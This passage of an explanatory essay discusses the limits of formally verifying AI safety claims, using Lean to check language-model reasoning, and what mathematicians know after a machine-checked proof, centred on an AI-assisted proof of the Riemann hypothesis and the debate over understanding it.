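Ammann acknowledges that as AI takes over finding proofs, trust will depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions. The program is therefore funding tools that help people find counterexamples and hidden assumptions. AI systems will also help write the specifications, which weakens the claim that nobody has to trust those systems. The plan lists this as an open question, because the benefit people can get from AI "depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are".

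### Can anyone specify "safe"?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that the wider proposal fails because proofs are about symbols. He argues that a proof applies to the physical world only if there is an accurate model and accurate measurements, and that nobody has either for the threats that matter most.

Biology is the hardest case. Tegmark and Omohundro's DNA synthesizer would need a proof that a sequence is harmless to humans. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, a critic compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The critic notes that scientists do not know the function of about 40% of human RNA, and that a proof would also have to account for quantum chemistry.

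A synthesizer could instead check that a sequence doesn't match any on a list of known pathogens. Somebody could formalize and verify that rule today, and it would be useful. But a new virus would pass, so passing the check doesn't show that a sequence is harmless to humans.

Critics often cite the halting problem to show that no method can verify every program. Omohundro replies to Dickson that engineers don't need such a method, because they can design their own programs to be verifiable. This is a good answer for software, and the verified parts of Signal support it, but it doesn't help with the human body, which nobody designed to be easy to verify.

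Omohundro also expected AI to prove theorems as well as someone with a PhD by 2026, and thought this would "open the floodgates" of safety applications. AI has passed that level, and large-scale verification of software followed. Biology still lacks formal models, because better theorem proving does not supply the missing measurements.

Other objections seem weaker. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a safety proof could lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories, and presents this as a reason to doubt that anyone can prove a real AI system safe. But engineers still build bridges with Newton's physics, which remains accurate enough after a century of relativity. A more realistic danger is that the model used in the proof leaves out an effect physicists already know about, as with the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

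In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young argues from computational complexity that checking software's behavior against its meaning is intractable. Even simplified versions of the problem are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. But when the answer to an NP-complete problem is yes, there is always a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. Proof-carrying code was designed for this situation, since it makes the untrusted party find the evidence. Young's result limits what anyone can find, so many safe systems may still lack a proof.

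Social properties raise a different difficulty, which is how to define them. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an AI system that provably never lies. Specifying this would require a formal definition of a lie, which would have to account for what the speaker believes and wants the listener to believe. Physicists may one day measure a virus well enough to predict its effects, but no measurement settles whether a misleading true statement counts as a lie. People have to decide that, and their answer may depend on the setting, such as a courtroom or a poker game.

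Large neural networks are also hard to verify because nobody designed their inner workings. Tegmark and Omohundro accept this and propose using neural networks to discover methods that ordinary programs then carry out. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small network that learned to add. An automated tool extracted the network's method as a Python program, and the verification language Dafny then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example. Addition has an agreed definition to check the program against, unlike a task such as summarizing a newspaper article fairly.

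### Checking a language model's reasoning

Proof assistants can also check a language model's reasoning step by step. A translator, usually another language model, writes each step as a formal statement with the earlier steps as hypotheses, and a prover looks for a proof or a disproof. Suppose somebody asks how many 40-seat buses it takes to carry 130 people. The model calculates 130/40 = 3.25 and concludes that 3 buses are enough. A faithful translation of the conclusion is 130 ≤ 3 × 40. Lean can disprove this because 3 × 40 is 120.

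A careless translation would hide the mistake:

```
example : 130 / 40 = 3 := by norm_num
```

Lean treats these as natural numbers, so it rounds the quotient down to 3 and accepts the statement. That answer leaves ten people behind, and a user who saw only that every step had passed would not notice the error.

A longer argument gives the translator more chances to go wrong. If each of 20 steps independently has a 95% chance of being translated faithfully, the chance that all 20 are faithful is 36%. It helps to translate the original question and the final answer separately and look for a direct proof. An error in an intermediate step then cannot affect what the theorem means.

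If the prover finds neither a proof nor a disproof, the step may be wrong, the translation may be bad, or the proof may be too hard to find. People who act only on proved conclusions would have to reject the answer in all three cases, so they would discard some correct answers. That may be acceptable when a mistake could crash a train, but not for most of the questions people ask a chatbot.

Many of those questions aren't mathematical at all, and then even a perfect translation settles less. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Suppose a language model concludes that the rule bans a mobility scooter. The argument is easy to write in Lean:

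```
example (Thing : Type) (Vehicle Banned : Thing → Prop)
    (scooter : Thing)
    (rule : ∀ x, Vehicle x → Banned x)   -- the park bans all vehicles
    (fact : Vehicle scooter) :           -- a scooter is a vehicle
    Banned scooter :=
  rule scooter fact
```

Lean accepts the proof, but lawyers would argue about `fact`, the assumption that a scooter counts as a vehicle. To decide that question, a court might consider the purpose of the rule, earlier cases and the consequences for disabled visitors.

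Legal rules also have exceptions. If a second rule allowed ambulances into the park, a lawyer would understand that it overrides the first. But if a translator added "no ambulance is banned" to the hypotheses, along with the facts that ambulances are vehicles and that one exists, the hypotheses would contradict each other. Lean would then accept a proof that the scooter is banned and another that it isn't. The translator has to rewrite the original rule as "all vehicles except ambulances" and revise it again for every new exception, including any that courts recognize later.

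Empirical arguments depend on how well the evidence fits the case. Suppose a drug helped 80 of 100 patients in a trial, and a language model predicts that it will probably help the next patient. One standard formula adds one success and one failure to the results, which gives a probability of 81/102, or about 79%. Lean can check the arithmetic and the derivation of the formula, but the derivation assumes that nothing relevant distinguishes the next patient from those in the trial. If the trial included only adults and the patient is a child, a doctor will question that assumption, but checking the proof will not reveal the problem.

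People may agree on every fact in an ethical argument and still disagree about its conclusion. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a medicine left, and a language model produces an argument for giving it to the patient who would gain the most years of life. Given a definition of "gain" and the doctors' estimates, a prover can confirm which patient that is. Someone who thinks the dose should go to whoever has waited longest will accept the calculation but reject the conclusion. Writing the argument formally would at least make its principle explicit, so the hospital's staff could see what they were being asked to accept.

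## What the reader knows after a successful check

Establishing that a mathematical statement is valid used to go together with understanding it, but a system like Lean lets people do the first without the second. Two days after Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the astrophysicist Angela Collier posted a joke about it in which someone demands credit for an AI-written proof that they can neither understand nor check, and adds that nobody else can check it either because it is 250,000 pages long. In *When science communicators spread misinformation*, sunshowers (2026) replied that outsiders can check the proof, and that the joke works only if they can't.

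The reply does not address Collier's point about understanding. Somebody who runs the checkers has learned that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but not why. One can also fairly ask whether they have verified anything or only trusted a different set of people.

### Verification or trust?

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, thinks that believing a theorem because it passed a check is a form of trust. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he writes that he believes theorems checked in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He follows Descartes's rule of accepting nothing until he is convinced of it himself, so he won't consider OpenAI's October results something he knows until he has studied them.

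Friedman borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis, the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. You become convinced by trying to picture a line that meets it in three and failing, which no one else can do for you.

A reader who trusts a successful check relies on the programmers who wrote the checkers and the mathematicians who vetted the definitions. Readers who did not run the check also rely on whoever did.

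But by Descartes's standard, mathematicians know very little of what they use, because they constantly cite theorems whose proofs they have never read. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls that about a century ago David Hilbert defined a mathematical proof as what is now called a formal proof. This let mathematicians boast that their subject, unlike the sciences, did not depend on trusting that somebody had done an experiment correctly. Nesterov calls this "a convenient lie", because as far as he knows nobody has ever submitted an article written in Hilbert's system. Alpöge's Lean code comes closer to meeting Hilbert's definition than almost anything in a journal.

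Both kinds of proof require trust, but of different kinds. Relying on a machine-checked proof is like weighing a parcel instead of reading the weight on its label. You trust the scale's manufacturer, but you can also try a second scale or put a known weight on the first. Similarly, you can run several checkers on an exported proof, and test the checkers on the invalid proofs in Joachim Breitner's Kernel Arena, which they should reject. Strangers with no stake in the result can repeat these checks.

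A referee's verdict is harder to recheck. An editor can ask for another opinion, but the second referee has to start from the beginning, and the twelve referees who studied the proof of the Kepler conjecture gave up after four years. Referees' mistakes are also hard for outsiders to see. Commelin (2023) quotes Peter Scholze recalling that he once had a full proof of the weight-monodromy conjecture, a problem in arithmetic geometry, that "passed the judgment of some top mathematicians" and then turned out to contain a fatal mistake.

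Friedman is therefore right that the reader relies on other people, but "appeal to authority" is too weak a description of a result that anyone with a large enough computer can test again.

### Who vouches for the definitions

Judging whether a formal statement has the right meaning is harder to repeat. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, explain why no program can take over this judgment completely. To compare a formal statement with an informal question, a program needs the question in formal form too. Someone then has to decide whether that second form is right, and however often you repeat this step, a person must make the final judgment. They adapt a 1988 argument by the philosopher James Fetzer that no proof can establish that a physical machine will behave like its formal description.

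Kallel and El Louadi's main example is a claimed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns infinite groups and the algebras that mathematicians build from them. The counterexample is one of ten results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs in August 2026. Its formal statement is 223 lines long and includes 22 definitions of its own. Within a day, a critic claimed that OpenAI's groups lacked a property the conjecture requires. A mathematician at OpenAI disagreed, other people questioned whether the critic's institution existed, and some asked language models which side was right. Four weeks later, Kallel and El Louadi could find no public report from a specialist who had read the statement and judged what it meant.

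Kallel and El Louadi say that the formal statement explicitly requires the disputed property and defines it in the standard way. If so, Lean would have rejected groups that lacked it, and rerunning the checkers would answer the critic. They treat this as a question for an expert, which seems to be a mistake. An expert is still needed to judge the other definitions, such as the one for the algebras.

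On that point the reader depends on testimony, and its quality varies a great deal. Several number theorists have examined Mathlib's one-line statement of the Riemann hypothesis and published their reasons for accepting it. For the Connes statement, OpenAI's files recorded only that AI agents had reviewed it. Kallel and El Louadi suggest that journals should name, credit and if possible pay the person who judges a formal statement, as a job separate from refereeing the proof.

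### Knowing that, knowing why, and using the idea

The first n odd numbers add up to n². Someone who knows only that this is true can conclude that the first 50 add up to 2,500.

You can see why it is true by arranging dots in a square with k dots on each side. To make the next larger square, you add k dots along one side, k along an adjacent side and one in the corner, or 2k + 1 in all. So each odd number of dots, added in order, turns one square into the next.

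The same idea works for cubes. To enlarge a cube of k × k × k blocks to the next size, you cover three of its faces and fill in three edges and a corner, which takes 3k² + 3k + 1 blocks. So 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 = 4³. Someone who had only checked the formula for odd numbers would have had no reason to think of this one for cubes.

After a successful check, the reader knows that the theorem is true, which can be very useful. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". Now that the hypothesis has been proved, the conclusions of those results hold unconditionally.

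One result that depends on the generalized hypothesis is about recognizing prime numbers. In 1976 Gary Miller described a quick test for evidence that an odd number n is not prime, which uses a second number called a base. Eric Bach later showed that if the generalized hypothesis holds, every n that isn't prime fails the test for some base below 2(ln n)². For a number with 100 digits, that means trying at most about 106,000 bases, which a laptop can do. Since November, passing the test for all of these bases proves that a number is prime, without having to assume the hypothesis. Other methods could already prove this for numbers of that size, so nobody's software has to change, but users of Miller's test gain a guarantee without understanding Alpöge's argument.

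Lean users routinely rely on theorems whose proofs they don't fully understand. According to lecture notes from MIT, they can do this once a theorem is in Mathlib because Lean checks that they apply it correctly.

A reader may learn nothing from a formal proof except that the theorem is true. In 2020 Mario Carneiro automatically translated a proof of the prime number theorem into Lean from another system, Metamath. The result was tens of thousands of lines of primitive code with no comments. Buzzard (2021), in *What is the point of computers?*, wrote that a human reader could learn nothing from it beyond the theorem's truth, and guessed that the first proofs computers wrote by themselves might look the same. The lack of explanation did no harm here, since anyone who wanted to know why the theorem holds could open a textbook.

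An AI-generated proof can also bring all three benefits quickly. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. On the same day, five mathematicians published a short version of the argument that they had checked themselves, and traced its main ideas to earlier work. One of them, Will Sawin, later added an explicit constant to the result. Kallel and El Louadi contrast this with the Connes case, where the proof came with a Lean certificate but no comparable group of readers.

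### Proof as a social process

In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued against program verification on the grounds that belief in a theorem comes from a social process. They gave the example of two teams of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same object. The teams exchanged proofs, and neither could find an error in the other's. Opinion turned against the Japanese result only when a third team produced another proof that supported the American result. The example shows that belief in a theorem can depend on a community, but also that the topologists needed a proof assistant, which would have rejected the faulty step if both teams had formalized their arguments.

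DeMillo and Lipton returned to the subject in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), after OpenAI released its 722 papers. In their view, a machine-verified proof that nobody can read conveys "a single bit", verified or not verified. They challenge AI companies to choose one theorem, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send somebody who can explain the result and answer questions from the audience.

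That would be a good test of whether anyone understands the proof, but not of whether the theorem is true, because a bad argument can persuade an audience. Alfred Kempe's flawed proof of the four-color theorem persuaded readers for a decade. The checkers apply the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so mathematicians who accept a Lean proof don't need to trust the language model that wrote it, though DeMillo and Lipton also say they must.

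They also play down the value of learning only that a statement is true, because a theorem that begins "if the Riemann hypothesis is true" is valid whether or not anyone has proved the hypothesis. But knowing that the hypothesis is true is all anyone needs to use the theorem's conclusion.

Some philosophers deny that an ordinary proof's value has anything to do with whether it can be formalized. According to *Epistemic Value of Proof*, formal correctness was never the goal, and formal errors matter because they are signs that the reasoning differs from successful mathematical reasoning. Thomas Hales cares more that mathematics is consistent and extraordinarily reliable "in support of science and civilization". An engineer who needs a theorem to hold will side with Hales, but a student who wants to prove the next theorem needs to understand the reasoning.

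In his classic 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the Fields medalist William Thurston argued that mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of the answer. He thought few of the people who objected to the computer proof of the four-color theorem doubted the result, and that they objected because they wanted to understand it.

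In the 1970s Thurston proved major theorems about foliations faster than other mathematicians could absorb them. A foliation divides a space into layers, somewhat like the pages of a book. Within a few years most other researchers had left the field, and mathematicians were advising each other to avoid it because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He believed that plenty of good problems remained, and he partly blamed the departures on his own papers, which assumed a background that few readers shared. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his way of thinking, and other people went on to prove many theorems with it.

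### The Fields medalists' declaration

AI systems can now do to many fields at once what Thurston did to foliations. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, signed a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas. Mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the proof until a student could learn it from a textbook. The signatories fear that companies will mass-produce "true/false" statements too quickly for anyone to do that work, and that the ideas will never become part of mathematics.

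More than 7,000 people had signed within a week, but Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind disagrees. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he predicts that the objections "will not age well". He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before. For example, no individual can fully absorb the proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Interpreting what an AI system produces may take many mathematicians, and Nguyen sees nothing wrong with that.

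The comparison is weaker than it looks. The classification is too long for one person to understand, but whoever wrote each part understood it at the time. Alpöge, by contrast, had not yet mastered large parts of the Riemann proof when he released it. A group of people can still interpret the proof together, but they first have to work out what its parts are.

Sang-il Oum, who leads a discrete mathematics group at the Institute for Basic Science, says in *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (정, 2026) that some companies care only about having solved a problem and neglect the work of understanding and developing the solution. Hyunwoo Kwon, a doctoral student at Brown University, worries about students who get one answer from a language model and never discover that the exercise has several. A reliable checker solves neither problem, because both can arise even when the answer is correct.

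### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

Formalization can also help people understand a proof. According to a presentation from Lean, Scholze spent much of 2019 "obsessed with the proof" of his theorem with Dustin Clausen. He still had small doubts when he proposed the Liquid Tensor Experiment. He had already seen experts approve a wrong proof, so their approval of this one would not have been enough to remove those doubts.

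Johan Commelin's team verified the proof with only minor corrections. The same presentation reports that they also simplified it, "without fully understanding the proof". This was possible because Lean displays the available facts and the statement left to prove at each point in a proof, so a contributor can work on one lemma without knowing how the whole argument fits together. If someone replaces a complicated construction with a simpler one, Lean shows which later steps no longer work. Commelin found this way that an explicit construction could replace one that mathematicians knew only to exist.

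Six months into the project, Scholze wrote in a blog post that when he proposed it, he had not understood why his own argument worked. The team had to formalize a good deal of convex geometry, which made him realize that the key step turns a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex problem about integers.

A shape is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The theorem involves measures of size that lead to non-convex shapes. For example, the set of points (x, y) with √|x| + √|y| ≤ 1 contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not their midpoint, (½, ½), because √½ + √½ is about 1.41. Many standard tools of analysis fail for such shapes, so moving to a convex problem helps a lot.

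Scholze called Lean "an assistant in navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is". But the team started with a proof written by people, divided it into lemmas that people could discuss, and could ask Scholze when they got stuck. Mathematicians who want to understand the Riemann proof have to start with 17 million lines of code.

### Explaining the Riemann proof

Terence Tao compared three AI-assisted results announced on November 20 by how well people understood them. In Torres's summary, the proof of blowup for the Euler equations was readable, the Navier–Stokes proof was readable but incomplete, and the proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis existed only in Lean. Scott Aaronson expected the Riemann proof to stand but thought extracting its ideas would take years.

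Alpöge was more optimistic. He wrote in his note that he had "just taken a step", that he intended to understand the argument and explain it, and that he expected it to be "massively simplified, likely immediately". The simplification did come quickly. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that volunteers who tried to delete unused code could remove only about 8% of it, and their version never compiled. They found that the final argument takes up 6.6% of the code, and that the rest builds the tools it needs, many of them established theories that Mathlib did not yet include.

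Jay estimates that a written version of Luke Sernau's compact edition would fill nearly 1,300 pages instead of 250,000, if each line needed as much prose as in the original. The estimate may be too low because compressed code probably needs more explanation per line, but a group of specialists could read a proof of roughly that length. The compact edition compiles in an hour or two on a 12-core computer with 24 gigabytes of memory, if the user already has a compiled copy of Mathlib, so more people can now run at least that part of the check themselves.

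Even a non-expert can follow an outline. The illustrated guide by nasqret (2026), in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, divides the argument into three parts:

1. The proof constructs certain weighted sums over the primes up to x and shows that, over long ranges of x, they never rise much above √x.
2. If the zeta function had a zero with real part β greater than ½, it would make such a sum swing up and down by roughly x to the power β. Suppose β were 0.6. At x = 10¹², the swings would be about 16 million, apart from a constant factor, while √x is only 1 million. The gap widens as x grows, so the upward swings would eventually break the bound, and no such zero can exist.
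3. The nontrivial zeros come in pairs, s and 1 − s. A zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6, which the second part rules out. Every nontrivial zero must therefore have real part exactly ½.

The guide describes the last two parts as well understood. The hard part is the bound, which relies on a chain of about √x theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another with a different group of symmetries. Alpöge writes that Claude suggested the length of the chain, and expects that line to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

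Nobody has yet written out a complete proof of the bound for human readers. By November 22, Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page explanation with the help of three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from the bound and reduces the bound to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), a shorter account from December 2, also leaves out the derivation of an arithmetic estimate it needs.

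The theorem is already established, so people can study the parts in any order without worrying that the theorem will fail. In an ordinary paper, thirteen unproved hypotheses would leave it open. Readers still have to be careful with each hypothesis, because Lean has checked the code but not Rubinstein's wording of the hypotheses.

It is too early to say how useful the ideas will be elsewhere. Alpöge expects the method to also prove the extended Riemann hypothesis, which covers larger number systems. To do that themselves, people would have to understand the bound well enough to adapt it. An AI system might adapt it first, and mathematicians would then know that another theorem is true and have a second proof to explain.
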